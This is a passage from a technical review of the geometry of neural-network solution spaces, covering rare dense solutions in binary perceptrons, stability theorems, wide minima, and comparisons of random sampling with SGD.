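The other theorem applies Pitt's inequality to the event that a group contains no solution. If the algorithm sometimes finds isolated solutions, each group must sometimes be empty. By Pitt's inequality, both groups are then sometimes empty at once, and the algorithm fails. An algorithm that almost never fails therefore can't return isolated solutions. But the guarantee is weak at practical failure rates. For an algorithm that fails on one dataset in a million, the bound in the proof still allows isolated solutions in more than 40% of runs.

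The true limit is probably lower than 0.842. Gong and colleagues expect the number of solutions near the output to behave like a Poisson variable, which equals 1 with probability at most 1/e, or about 37%. They leave open whether the true limit is zero.

### Reliable and stable means rare

All but a fraction e^(−c√N) of the solutions have no other solution within δN weights, by the strong-freezing theorem. Gong and Li combined this with the second theorem, setting ι = δ, to show that for Gaussian patterns, any stable algorithm that finds a solution with probability tending to 1 also returns one from that tiny fraction with probability tending to 1. This holds at every density and margin where such an algorithm exists.

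A uniform draw would almost never find a non-isolated solution, because isolated solutions outnumber non-isolated ones by a factor of at least about e^(c√N). This factor is the ratio of numbers in the odds formula used earlier for schemers. The count is correct, but it gives the wrong forecast for the algorithm, whose odds of ending at an isolated solution go to zero. The average isolated solution must therefore be less likely to be reached than the average non-isolated one, by a factor even larger than the ratio of their numbers.

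The theorem doesn't establish what the rare solutions look like. A solution is non-isolated if even one other solution differs from it in at most δN weights, so an algorithm's output needn't be in a dense cluster. The simulations and replica calculations described earlier are evidence that it usually is, and Barbier and colleagues note similar findings for the symmetric model.

How much this explains about real algorithms depends on which of them are stable. One large class of algorithms computes each output weight as a polynomial in the pattern entries, clipped to lie between −1 and 1. If the polynomials have degree D and the outputs are of normal size, the average squared distance between the two outputs is at most a constant times DηN, which is small enough whenever D grows more slowly than N/ln N. If a widely used conjecture about low-degree polynomials holds, reliably finding an isolated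 solution would then take close to exponential time, hardly better than guessing.

Algorithms that exploit exact algebraic structure can escape this kind of obstacle. In random XORSAT, each constraint fixes whether the sum of a few bits is odd or even. Gong and Li point out that Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, solves these problems even when their solutions are frozen. In that case, changing one equation can change a fixed fraction of the bits in the answer, so the method is highly unstable. The binary perceptron has no known algebraic structure like this.

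### Drawing a fair sample

El Alaoui and Gamarnik had already proved a related result for the symmetric perceptron. At every density below capacity, no stable algorithm can sample even approximately uniformly from the solutions. An algorithm is stable here if the distribution of its outputs barely changes when the data change slightly.

The proof compares distributions by how far probability must move to turn one into the other. A slight change in the data moves the uniform distribution over solutions by at least √(δN), because almost every solution for the original data is far from every solution for the changed data. If an algorithm's outputs were nearly uniform both before and after the change, its output distribution would have to move about as far. A stable algorithm's output distribution doesn't move that far, so its outputs can't be nearly uniform in both cases.

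The result also covers Boolean circuits of limited size and depth, and samplers based on diffusion if the quantities they estimate vary smoothly enough with the data. A random walk that steps between neighbouring solutions fails simply because the solutions aren't connected. El Alaoui and Gamarnik believe that no polynomial-time sampler exists at any density, although proving it would settle a famous open question in complexity theory. Yet at low densities, efficient and stable algorithms do find solutions of the symmetric perceptron, so finding a solution can be much easier than sampling one uniformly at random.

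They infer from this that the solutions found must be highly atypical, but that doesn't strictly follow, because an algorithm could return a few peculiar isolated solutions and still be far from uniform. Gong and colleagues could rule this out in the symmetric model only at short range, for solutions isolated up to about √N/(ln N)² weights, which is about 5 when N is a million. Their argument needs noise that helps one setting to also help its neighbours. Because each sum has both an upper and a lower limit, they could guarantee this only in a ball so small that no sum comes near both limits. An algorithm might also get most of the weights right and fix the rest at the end, so it is less clear what such short-range results imply.

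### The overlap gap property

Instead, most proofs that stable algorithms fail use the overlap gap property. In its simplest form, a problem has this property if the overlap between a solution to one dataset and a solution to a slightly different dataset is never in some intermediate range, say between 0.6 and 0.8. The proofs require the same gap to hold all along a path of small changes from one dataset to an independent one. A stable algorithm's output changes only a little at each step, so its overlap with the first output, which starts at 1 and ends much lower, must pass through the forbidden range. At that point, the two outputs can't both be solutions. Refined versions of the property forbid certain arrangements of three or more solutions.

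An overlap gap rules out finding any solution at all, but it appears only at high enough densities. In the symmetric model with κ = 1, solutions exist up to a density of 1.816 patterns per weight. *Ultrametric OGP* (Stojnic, 2026) reports that earlier work had shown gaps starting at 1.71 for pairs of solutions and 1.667 for triples. It lowers the figure to about 1.622 by considering solutions arranged in a tree. The local-entropy calculation puts the limit of efficient algorithms at about 1.58, which is close to the overlap-gap figure but doesn't yet match it.

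Gong and colleagues didn't use an overlap gap because isolation only restricts the overlap between solutions to the same dataset, while the argument compares solutions to different datasets. An overlap gap also doesn't prove that a problem is hard for all algorithms. Stojnic cites a shortest-path problem that has an overlap gap but can be solved by efficient algorithms.

A branching version of the property gives exact limits for some algorithms. *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (Huang, Sellke and Sun, 2026) determines exactly which distributions of the weighted sums Lipschitz algorithms can produce. The output of a Lipschitz algorithm changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the data. Examples include approximate message passing and Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise. The answer comes from an optimal-control problem about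 steering a single random path. Nobody yet knows which distributions an unlimited search could produce.

So we can predict what a class of algorithms can reach without first describing the full set of possible outcomes. But the prediction is about distributions, so it is unaffected by any vanishing fraction of the patterns and doesn't directly show when an algorithm can satisfy all of them.

### Algorithms with guarantees

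The simplest way to choose the weights is by majority vote. Weight i takes the sign that most patterns have in their i-th entry, after each pattern is multiplied by its label as before. The weighted sums then average √(2/(πα)) × √N, with a standard deviation of about √N. At α = 0.3, the average is only 1.46 standard deviations above zero, so about 7% of the patterns fail. At α = 0.005, it is 11 standard deviations above zero, and failures are extremely rare. But the number of patterns grows with N, so some will fail in a large enough network.

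Kim and Roche fixed this in 1998 by voting in stages. Their algorithm sets the weights block by block, and patterns whose running sums are too low have more influence on later blocks. They proved that it works up to a density of 0.005. Researchers later proved that the algorithm is stable, so the solutions it finds are almost certainly not isolated.

*Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron* (Li, Schramm and Zhou, 2024) raised the proven density to 0.1. Its algorithm first lets each weight take any value between −1 and 1. Among the points that satisfy every pattern with room to spare, it uses linear programming to find the one furthest in a random direction. This point is a corner of the allowed region, where at least N constraints hold with equality. At most M of these constraints come from patterns, so at α = 0.1 at least 90% of the weights are already +1 or −1. The remaining weights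 then take a random walk in small steps, and each stops when it reaches +1 or −1. Gong and colleagues expect this algorithm to be stable, but nobody has proved it.

Jo and Lee (2026), in *The Exact Online Threshold for the Asymmetric Binary Perceptron*, more than tripled that density, even though their algorithm has to fix weight i after seeing only the first i entries of each pattern and can't change it later. Each choice of sign can raise the patterns' expected sums by only a limited total amount. A plain majority vote divides this amount equally, while Jo and Lee's algorithm gives more to the patterns whose sums are behind. They showed that the highest density any such online algorithm can handle is 2/(πE), where E is the smallest average squared push that will bring a randomly wandering sum above zero. A computer-assisted proof puts this density between 0.327 and 0.367.

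Jo and Lee's algorithm avoids isolated solutions, and showing this doesn't require a stability theorem. They proved that below the threshold every weighted sum is at least ρ√N when the algorithm finishes, for some fixed ρ above 0. Reversing one weight changes a sum by at most twice the largest pattern entry, which is of order √(ln N). In a large network, all N settings that differ from the output in one weight are therefore solutions too. Strong freezing means that typical solutions are isolated, so the output is a rare solution.

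| Method | Densities where it works | Evidence | Is it stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multistage majority (Kim and Roche) | Below 0.005 | Proof | Proved |
| Linear program and rounding (Li and colleagues) | Up to 0.1 | Proof | Expected |
| Online steering (Jo and Lee) | Below 0.327 | Proof | Not needed to exclude isolated solutions |
| Reinforced belief propagation | Up to about 0.74 | Simulation | Not proved |

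The last method in the table, a form of message passing, estimates for each weight how strongly the patterns favour +1 over −1. It feeds each estimate back as a bias that grows until every weight settles on a value. This method works at more than twice the density that any proof covers. For densities between about 0.33 and 0.74, the claim that successful algorithms find rare solutions therefore depends on simulations, or on the assumption that the algorithms are stable.

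How close algorithms can get to capacity also depends on the required margin. For large positive margins, Li and colleagues' algorithm works almost up to capacity. For very negative margins κ, which let each sum fall well below zero, capacity exceeds the highest density their algorithm can handle by a factor of order κ². They found an overlap gap within a factor of order (ln |κ|)² above that density, so stable algorithms can't do much better.

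### Searching for dense regions on purpose

The algorithms described so far reach rare solutions without being designed to. In 2016, Baldassi, Borgs and colleagues proposed searching for dense regions directly by running several coupled copies of a network. The idea follows from the weighting 𝒩(w, d)^y used to calculate local entropy. When y is a whole number, this weight is the number of ordered lists of y solutions that all lie at distance d from w. So a search that moves a centre w and y copies together, and requires every copy to fit the data, favours centres with many solutions around them.

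A penalty on the distance between the copies pulls them together, and the search slowly strengthens this penalty until they agree. An isolated solution can't attract the group because it has room for only one copy. Baldassi, Borgs and colleagues added this coupling to simulated annealing, a search that accepts some harmful changes at first and fewer as it goes on. In their tests on the binary perceptron, the time to find a solution grew exponentially with N for ordinary annealing, but only polynomially for the coupled version.

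Entropy-SGD, which Chaudhari and colleagues introduced in the same year, carries the idea over to networks with continuous weights. It replaces the loss L(w) with

L_γ(w) = −ln ∫ exp(−L(w′) − (γ/2)|w − w′|²) dw′.

The integral is large when many settings w′ near w have low loss, and γ determines how near they must be. The gradient of the new loss is γ(w − ⟨w′⟩), where ⟨w′⟩ is the average of the nearby settings, weighted towards those with low loss. The algorithm takes a series of noisy gradient steps around w to estimate this average, then moves w towards it.

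The strength of the preference for wide valleys can be calculated for a single weight x. If the loss near the bottom of a valley is L₀ + hx²/2, the new loss at the bottom is L₀ + ½ ln((h + γ)/2π). With γ = 1, the new loss is 1.96 higher for a narrow valley with h = 100 than for a wide one with h = 1 and the same L₀. With more weights, the narrow valley would have to be deeper by 1.96 for each weight along which it is this narrow to match the wide valley's new loss.

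Entropy-SGD is designed to favour wide valleys, so its behaviour is not evidence that ordinary SGD favours them too. No theorem like those for the binary perceptron covers SGD on deep networks. The perceptron theorems assume random patterns and weights of ±1, whereas deep networks learn structured data with continuous weights. Extending the argument to deep networks would require showing that a full training run is stable and that typical solutions are in some sense isolated. Isolation needs a different definition when weights are continuous, because any solution that satisfies every pattern with some margin has other solutions arbitrarily close to it. Gong and colleagues suggest calling a small cluster isolated if its distance from all other solutions is much greater than its width. Whether stable algorithms can find such clusters is an open problem even for a single neuron with continuous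 weights.

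## Networks with continuous weights and several layers

With continuous weights, any solution with a positive margin lies in a region of solutions that has positive volume. Solutions can still differ in how wide this region is and whether it connects to other regions.

Typical solutions are isolated in the binary perceptron but not when weights are continuous, and the same estimate explains both. In the binary perceptron, a typical solution remains a solution after a random change to a fraction d of its weights with a probability of about e^(−cN√d), where c is a constant. There are only about e^(Nd ln(1/d)) settings at distance d, which is too few for any to be solutions when d is small. A formula of the same form holds for continuous weights if d stands for (1 − overlap)/2, which equals the fraction of changed weights in the binary case. But continuous weights have a continuum of settings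 at every distance, and even a tiny share of a continuum has positive volume. The local entropy is then the logarithm of a volume, so a negative value means that the volume is small, whereas with binary weights it would mean that there are no solutions. Physicists judge how wide a region is by comparing its local entropy with the value it would have if there were no patterns.

### One convex piece

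The spherical perceptron has N continuous weights whose squares add up to N, so its settings lie on a sphere of radius √N. As before, a solution with margin κ gives every pattern a weighted sum of at least κ√N.

When κ is zero or positive, the solutions form a single piece. The sums for a weighted average of two solutions are averages of theirs, so they are all at least κ√N. This average lies inside the sphere, and stretching it back to the surface multiplies every sum by a factor of at least 1. Since κ isn't negative, no sum drops below the limit. Every point on the shortest path between two solutions is therefore a solution too. For κ = 0, the piece shrinks to a point at Gardner's capacity of 2 patterns per weight. Training may favour some parts of the piece over others, but it can't end up in a separate piece because there are none.

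When κ is negative, stretching the midpoint of two solutions can make it fail a pattern that both solutions satisfy. At κ = −0.5 and one pattern per weight, two typical solutions have an overlap of about 0.26, so their midpoint has to be stretched by a factor of 1.26. A pattern whose sum is −0.5√N in both solutions then has a sum of −0.63√N, which is below the threshold of −0.5√N. *Structure of solutions to continuous constraint satisfaction problems* (2025) describes the patterns as obstacles on the sphere. Each obstacle covers exactly half of the sphere at κ = 0. When κ is negative, it covers less than half (about 31% at κ = −0.5), so the shortest path between two allowed points may run through it.

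A classifier with a negative margin may get the sign of a sum wrong, which makes it undesirable in practice. Physicists study the model because it is one of the simplest non-convex problems with continuous weights.

### A star-shaped solution space

Annesi, Lauditi and colleagues (2023), in *The star-shaped space of solutions of the spherical negative perceptron*, used the replica method to find out which solutions a shortest path can join. They calculated the typical overlap between solutions with different margins, and from it the fraction of patterns that fail along the path. Their equations give these thresholds for κ = −0.5 and α = 1:

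| Margin of the solution | Where shortest paths contain only solutions |
|---|---|
| −0.50 (typical) | Not between two typical solutions |
| Above about −0.40 | Between any two such solutions |
| Above about −0.30 | Throughout the region spanned by any number of such solutions |
| Above about −0.17 | From such a solution to almost any other, including typical ones |

The patterns that a typical solution only just satisfies set the last threshold. Taking a small step towards another solution and then stretching lowers the sums of some of these patterns, unless the other solution's margin is at least −0.5 × p, where p is the overlap between the two solutions. Here p is about 0.34, so the threshold is about −0.17.

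The solution space is star-shaped, with a core of high-margin solutions. Margins go up to about 0.47 at this density. The direct path between two typical solutions contains failures, but a detour through the core avoids them. The core contains an exponentially small share of the volume, so a uniform draw would almost never land in it.

Annesi and colleagues then compared the solutions that three algorithms found. A careful run of simulated annealing found solutions that matched the predictions for typical ones. SGD on the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, found more robust solutions. When separate SGD runs started from random weights, the path between their solutions had no failures, even when training stopped at the first solution. When they started pairs of SGD runs from typical solutions instead, the failures between them vanished after a few passes through the data.

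The third algorithm was the classic perceptron rule, which corrects the weights whenever a pattern fails. With small enough steps, it returned solutions less robust than typical ones, because many of their sums lay right at the limit. These solutions are also rare under the uniform measure, so knowing that training finds rare solutions isn't enough to predict that it finds robust ones.

### When wide regions break up

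In *Typical and atypical solutions in non-convex neural networks*, Baldassi, Malatesta and colleagues (2023) calculated that when the weights lie on a sphere and the margin is negative, a typical solution has a positive volume of other solutions at every distance from it, at every density up to capacity. As in the binary perceptron, solutions with higher margins are exponentially rarer and have higher local entropy.

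They found the density at which the wide regions break up by following the solutions with the highest margin. At low densities, the local entropy around such a solution rises steadily with distance, up to the typical distance between solutions. Beyond a threshold density, it peaks at a shorter distance and then falls, which suggests that the wide region has split into pieces of limited size. At κ = −0.5, the threshold is near α = 4.2. In simulations with 2000 weights, failures on the shortest path between separate SGD solutions appeared at about the same density. Curved paths without failures may still exist, so the simulations don't prove that the pieces are disconnected.

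With continuous weights, SGD and a message-passing method kept finding solutions beyond the threshold, apparently up to capacity, whereas no algorithm tested with binary weights passed the corresponding threshold. The capacity itself is uncertain in the continuous model, because replica symmetry fails at high densities and the best available figure comes from an approximation. Baldassi, Malatesta and colleagues cite a theorem by El Alaoui and Sellke that supports the simulations. By this theorem, a certain algorithm works arbitrarily close to capacity if the problem has no overlap gap, but nobody has proved that this condition holds.

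So rare wide regions matter less here than in the binary perceptron, where an efficient search apparently has to reach them to succeed. In the negative-margin model, training can find both typical and rare solutions, and the algorithm and loss determine which it finds.

### How cross-entropy steers training

For a perceptron, the cross-entropy loss on one pattern is

ℓ(x) = (1/2γ) × ln(1 + e^(−2γx)),

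where x is the amount by which the pattern's sum, divided by √N, exceeds the required margin, and γ controls how sharply the loss bends. The slope of the loss determines how hard gradient descent pushes the sum upwards, and its size is 1/(1 + e^(2γx)). With γ = 1, the push is 0.5 for a pattern exactly at the limit and still 0.12 at x = 1. A loss that only counts errors has no such preference, because it is zero for every solution. Cross-entropy is lower for solutions in which few patterns are close to failing, and these are the solutions that tolerate changes to their weights.

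The preference weakens as γ grows. With γ = 5, the push at x = 1 is only 0.00005, and in the limit of infinite γ all solutions have the same loss. *Shaping the learning landscape in neural networks around wide flat minima* (Baldassi, Pittorino and Zecchina, 2019) used the replica method to calculate the effect for the binary perceptron. At 0.4 patterns per weight and γ = 1 or 2, the settings with the lowest cross-entropy had almost the highest possible local entropy at short distances. At infinite γ, these settings were isolated. At 0.6 patterns per weight, γ = 3 was large enough to find a dense region, but γ = 1 was too small. A low γ can also leave a few patterns misclassified, because improving many other sums may reduce the loss more.

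One simulation varied only the loss. Simulated annealing on the binary perceptron got stuck with many errors when it minimised the number of errors, but it worked up to fairly high densities when it minimised the cross-entropy.

In ordinary training nobody sets γ explicitly, but it effectively rises as the weights grow, because multiplying the output by a constant has the same effect as changing γ. In networks with continuous weights, Baldassi, Pittorino and Zecchina found that slowing this growth led SGD to wider minima.

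Their evidence for continuous weights was numerical, but Baldassi, Malatesta and colleagues later did a replica calculation for the negative-margin perceptron. They replaced the uniform measure over solutions with one that gives each weight setting a probability proportional to e^(−β × cross-entropy loss), and let β go to infinity so that only the settings with the lowest loss count. At κ = −0.5, α = 3 and γ = 5, the predicted local entropy closely matched that of solutions found by SGD in a network with 1000 weights. The uniform measure had predicted the wrong local entropy for these solutions, and including the loss corrected this without modeling the path SGD takes. This method can work only when training gets close to the lowest loss and the path doesn't affect which minimum it reaches.

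### Wide minima in two-layer networks

Baldassi, Pittorino and Zecchina also studied the committee machine, which has a layer of K hidden neurons. Each neuron receives its own share of the inputs and returns +1 or −1, and the network's output is the majority vote. Training adjusts the continuous weights of the hidden neurons, while the second layer, which takes the vote, is fixed.

Earlier replica calculations had shown that, with three hidden neurons, the typical solutions of this network form one connected region up to 1.76 random patterns per weight, then split into many clusters, and disappear at about 3.02, the network's capacity. When the number of hidden neurons K is very large, the split comes at about 2.95, and the capacity grows in proportion to √(ln K).

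Baldassi, Pittorino and Zecchina looked for wide minima by imagining many copies of the network, with the same overlap between every pair, and calculating how large a share of such groups can consist entirely of solutions. In a wide minimum, this share is close to 1 over a range of distances. They found rare wide minima alongside the more numerous narrow ones, both for three hidden neurons and for very many. The calculation assumes a particular replica structure, and they expected corrections to it to be tiny.

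Whether training can reach wide minima depends on the architecture, because some networks have none. One example is the parity machine, which differs from the committee machine only in multiplying the hidden neurons' outputs instead of taking a vote. In the parity machine, fitting M random patterns reduces the available volume by a factor of 2^M at every fixed distance, however short. Changing one hidden neuron's output always reverses the product, whereas a vote stays the same if the majority is large enough.

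In simulations, they trained committee machines with nine hidden neurons and 999 weights on 1000 random patterns. Five methods all fitted the data, but the widths of their solutions differed considerably. From widest to narrowest, the order was:

1. Focusing belief propagation, a message-passing method designed to seek out dense regions.
2. Twenty coupled copies of least-action learning, a fast rule that corrects whichever hidden neuron is easiest to fix.
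3. SGD on the cross-entropy with slowly growing γ.
4. The same SGD with rapidly growing γ.
5. A single copy of least-action learning.

Least-action learning worked at higher densities than the gradient-based methods and needed few passes through the data. So an efficient algorithm can settle in narrow regions when the weights are continuous. The ranking only compares the algorithms with each other, so it doesn't show how far any algorithm's solution was from a typical one. On a small set of clothing images, where there was something to generalise, networks in wider minima tended to make fewer errors on new images.

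### Solutions exist before training can find them

In a model studied in *Learning through atypical "phase transitions" in overparameterized neural networks* (Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues, 2021), wide solutions never become the majority, even when the network has far more weights than it needs, as modern networks do. The teacher is a binary perceptron with D weights that labels random inputs with D entries each. The student passes each input through a fixed layer of N random neurons, then learns N binary weights on their outputs. Adding neurons makes the student larger without changing the task.

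According to replica calculations, when there are twice as many patterns as input entries, solutions exist with fewer than 1.045 patterns per learned weight, but wide connected regions of solutions exist only with fewer than 0.906 patterns per weight. For 10,000 patterns, solutions therefore appear when the student has about 9,570 weights, and wide regions appear when it has about 11,040. Between these two sizes, all solutions are isolated or in small clusters.

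None of the tested algorithms found solutions in that gap. They began to succeed once the network was large enough for the rare wide regions to appear. Even in much larger networks, isolated solutions remained exponentially more numerous than solutions in the wide regions. Simulated annealing could find isolated solutions in small networks, where its error rate on new inputs matched the prediction for typical solutions. But it eventually stopped working when Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues enlarged the network while keeping all the ratios fixed.

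The two thresholds are predictions of the replica method, and the evidence that algorithms fail between them comes from simulations. In their 2026 review, Zecchina and Perrupato still describe the hardness of the gap as a conjecture. They add that continuous models can be even more complicated, because the solutions may form clusters within clusters without end.

Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues looked for a similar gap in a committee machine with continuous weights, trained on 10,005 patterns. SGD and focusing belief propagation solved fewer than half of the datasets when the network had under 3600 weights. Near that size, separate SGD runs still ended far apart. Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues took this distance as a sign that many solutions already existed in smaller networks, because in a convex model the solutions would merge into one as they ran out. This is weak evidence by itself,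 since the typical solutions of the binary perceptron are also far apart at capacity. The solutions also tolerated small random changes to their weights, which is stronger evidence because it would be surprising if the network could barely fit the data. But the gap remains an inference without a calculation of the size at which solutions first exist in this network.

In another experiment, networks with five hidden layers were trained to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Some runs started from ordinary random weights and others from an adversarial starting point, chosen to mislead training. The two groups needed different numbers of weights to fit the data, and their test errors levelled off at different values. A given network has the same solutions wherever training starts, so the volumes of those solutions can't explain the difference.

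### Flatness in deep networks

There is no replica calculation of typical solutions for deep networks to compare with, so researchers study how training moves between solutions they can find. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) constructed a path of low loss between two trained image classifiers, then ran SGD and projected every step back onto the path. The networks drifted towards the flatter parts of the path, and the drift was stronger when SGD was noisier. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) interprets such behaviour as a bias towards high local entropy. If that is right, the noise in SGD favours wide regions, on top of any preference the loss creates.

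*Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026) compared SGD with a version of L-BFGS, an optimizer that estimates the curvature of the loss to choose its steps. SGD found flatter solutions with lower barriers between them. These solutions also lay closer to a common centre, while those found by L-BFGS formed a wider shell around nearly the same centre. The arrangement resembles the negative-margin perceptron, where robust solutions lie closer together than typical ones. But the solutions found by either optimizer could be far from typical, and checking this requires a sample of solutions that no optimizer has selected.

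## Random sampling compared with gradient descent

Drawing random weights until a network fits the training data S produces solutions without an optimizer. Researchers call this method Guess and Check. It returns a function f with probability P_B(f | S), while training with SGD returns f with probability P_SGD(f | S). Several groups have compared the two probabilities since 2020, with conflicting results.

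### Why random solutions can generalise

Random weights produce simple functions far more often than complex ones, as the counts from the seven-bit network showed. If they produced all functions equally often, Guess and Check would have almost no chance of working.

Image classifiers show the same bias. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) measured a function's complexity as the share of images for which a small change would switch the network's answer. Functions with fewer such images were more probable under random weights and also made fewer errors on new handwritten digits.

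With enough data, this bias makes Guess and Check generalise. Suppose random weights compute the true function with probability p. A function that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs fits n random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is below e^(−εn). On average, then, the bad functions that survive the data have a total probability of at most e^(−εn). The true function always survives, so the survivors as a whole have a probability of at least p. The chance that Guess and Check returns a function with an error rate above ε is therefore at most

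e^(−εn) / p.

If p is 10^−30, about 740 examples are enough to reduce the chance of an error rate above 10% to 1%. The formula doesn't include the number of weights. Buzaglo and colleagues prove a bound of this kind, in which the number of examples needed depends on ln(1/p).

With 16 examples, the same formula guarantees nothing at ε = 10% unless p exceeds 20%. The guarantee for random solutions is therefore strongest on large datasets, where nobody can run Guess and Check because it might need up to 1/p draws. The bound also depends on the target function. Pakman and colleagues therefore argue that the volume hypothesis is a consequence of simplicity bias and not a separate principle. In their view, whether a solution generalises depends on the target function, and solutions that generalise well have a large volume when that function is simple.

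### SGD as an approximate Bayesian sampler

Mingard and colleagues compared P_B and P_SGD one function at a time. In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1024 neurons to tell even digits from odd ones, using 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They defined a network's function as the labels it gave to 100 further images, so there were 2^100, or about 10^30, possible functions. To estimate P_SGD, they trained the network a million times from different random weights, stopped each run once it fitted all the training images, and counted how often each function came up.

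Almost no random network fits 10,000 images, so Mingard and colleagues couldn't use Guess and Check to estimate the other probability. They used the neural network Gaussian process instead. In a very wide network with random weights, the outputs on any set of images follow a joint Gaussian distribution, whose correlations depend on how similar the images are. Conditioning this distribution on some of its values takes only linear algebra. They conditioned it on the training images having outputs near their target values of +1 or −1, drew outputs for the 100 test images a million times, and kept only the signs.

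The Gaussian process misclassified 1.61% of the test images on average, and SGD misclassified 1.88%. Functions found by both methods made up 99.96% of the Gaussian process draws and 97.70% of the SGD runs. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of each method's results, and the two methods' probabilities for a common function usually agreed to within a factor of ten. A uniform draw over functions would give very different results, since only about one function in 10^25 makes three or fewer errors on the test images.

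Other optimizers gave similar results, as did networks trained on pictures of clothing and on film reviews. Agreement improved as the training set grew from 1000 to 20,000 images. Surprisingly, the neural tangent kernel, a theory of gradient descent with very small steps in very wide networks, matched SGD less well than the Gaussian process did. The functions found with the kernel accounted for only 65.8% of the SGD runs.

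The agreement is less impressive than the huge number of possible functions makes it look. Mingard and colleagues noticed that a learner's errors on different test images are roughly independent, and that some images are much harder than others. In that case, 100 error probabilities, most of them close to zero, determine the probabilities of all 2^100 functions. Any two accurate learners that tend to misclassify the same few images would agree about as well.

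The estimate of P_B is also not quite what Guess and Check would give, because it assumes infinite width and requires outputs near ±1 on the training images, whereas Guess and Check requires only the right sign. Since SGD never produced functions with many errors, Mingard and colleagues could only conjecture that the probabilities of such functions under SGD are as small as their volumes.

### Guess and Check on a few images

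In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues ran Guess and Check itself and proposed the volume hypothesis. They used a version of LeNet, a small image classifier, with over 10,000 weights, and drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The task was to distinguish two classes of image after seeing 2 to 32 training examples. If a random network's label for each example were a coin flip, fitting 32 examples would take about four billion draws, so the datasets had to be small.

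The network could fit the training images and still misclassify all 10,000 test images, yet the random solutions did much better than linear classifiers and about as well as SGD. But the comparison with SGD was between networks with similar training loss. In slides for a talk on the work, Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that SGD would do far better than Guess and Check without this restriction, because most random solutions have higher losses. They also tried gradient-free searches on larger datasets and again saw accuracy similar to SGD's, though they say these searches don't test the volume hypothesis directly.

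Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the apparent tie to the starting weights. They trained 2000 LeNets with each method on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6% on new images and Guess and Check 82.8%. They also tried Kaiming initialisation, the standard way to set starting weights, which scales each layer's weights according to its number of inputs. SGD then reached 96.3%, while Guess and Check did no better than before. LeNet's neurons are ReLUs, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, so multiplying all the weights in a layer by a positive constant never changes the network's classifications.

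SGD is sensitive to this scale because large weights produce large outputs, and the cross-entropy loss has very little gradient on examples that the network already classifies correctly by a wide margin. With starting weights between −1 and 1, training therefore almost stopped as soon as the network fitted the data, leaving many images close to the decision boundary.

Peleg and Hein also disputed the claim by Chiang and colleagues that wider networks make Guess and Check more accurate. Chiang and colleagues had compared networks of different widths at equal loss, after dividing each network's output by a number calculated from the size of its weights. Peleg and Hein divided instead by an estimate of how steeply the output can change with the input, which ties the loss more closely to the distance between an image and the decision boundary. At equal loss by this measure, wider networks did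 worse under Guess and Check. Because the choice of normalisation reverses the conclusion, Peleg and Hein relied on test accuracy instead.

By that standard, widening the network improved SGD but left Guess and Check almost unchanged. It also didn't change the probability that a random network fits the training data. Adding layers usually hurt both methods, though it sometimes left SGD unchanged. The experiments covered three types of network and two image collections, with at most 32 training examples.

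Another experiment started SGD from solutions that Guess and Check found. These solutions already classified every training image correctly, but SGD improved their test accuracy in almost all cases, and the final networks were about as good as networks trained from ordinary starting weights. So SGD moves away from typical solutions even when it has no training errors left to correct, as it did in the spherical perceptron.

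The cross-entropy loss is an obvious reason for the higher accuracy of networks trained by SGD, but it may not be the only one. After a single pass through the data, these networks had losses in the same range as the random solutions, and they were still more accurate than random solutions with equal loss.

### High-volume solutions at low loss

Physicists who measured volumes by simulation reached the opposite conclusion. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, trained a small network to classify points arranged in spirals and estimated the volume of weight settings at each combination of training and test performance. At zero training error, or very low loss, settings with very high test accuracy made up most of the volume.

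In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (2025), Yang, Zhang and colleagues extended this to four tasks, with training sets of 40 to 2500 examples. They calculated the volume of settings with a given training loss and test accuracy by adapting algorithms that physicists use to simulate molecules. With 250 MNIST images, the settings that filled most of the low-loss volume were about 76% accurate on new images, compared with 68% for those found by SGD. In the version published in 2026, high-volume settings generally did better than those found by SGD, and the advantage was larger in narrower networks.

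This advantage supports the idea that good solutions fill most of the space, but it is a problem for using volume to forecast the result of training. If typical low-loss solutions are eight points more accurate than trained ones, training isn't sampling solutions in proportion to their volume. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* offers an explanation for networks that fit their training data long before they generalise. In its account, gradient-based optimizers have an effect like cooling a liquid too quickly, and trap the network in solutions that generalise badly.

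### Wang–Landau sampling

Pakman and colleagues proposed that the disagreement comes from dataset size, since Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 examples and Yang and colleagues had used more. To test this, Pakman and colleagues needed the accuracy of typical solutions for up to 600 images in ten classes. A classifier that guessed at random would fit 600 such images once in 10^600 attempts, so Guess and Check was infeasible.

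They used Wang–Landau sampling, which physicists introduced in 2001 to count the arrangements of a system at each energy. Their networks had weights of +1 or −1, so the number of possible settings was finite. Let g(A, Q) be the number of weight settings that classify A training images and Q test images correctly.

For example, among strings of ten binary digits, 252 have five ones and only one has none. A walk that flips a random digit at each step therefore spends about a quarter of its time on strings with five ones and about a thousandth on the string with none. Suppose the walk instead accepts each move with probability min(1, g(old)/g(new)), where g is the number of strings with a given number of ones. It then accepts a move from four ones to five with probability 210/252, or 83%, always accepts the reverse move, and in the long run spends equal time at every number of ones. Wang–Landau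 sampling is used when g is unknown. It adjusts an estimate of g until the visits even out, at which point the estimate must be proportional to the true counts.

For a neural network, the procedure is as follows:

1. Set every g(A, Q) to 1, and start from some setting of the weights.
2. Reverse a few random weights and calculate the new training and test accuracies.
3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(old)/g(new)). Otherwise keep the old setting.
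4. Multiply g at the current pair of accuracies by a factor f, which starts at e ≈ 2.718. This makes the walk less likely to return to pairs it has already visited often.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the visits are nearly even, for example when the least-visited pair has 80% of the average number. Then replace f by √f, reset the visit counts and continue.
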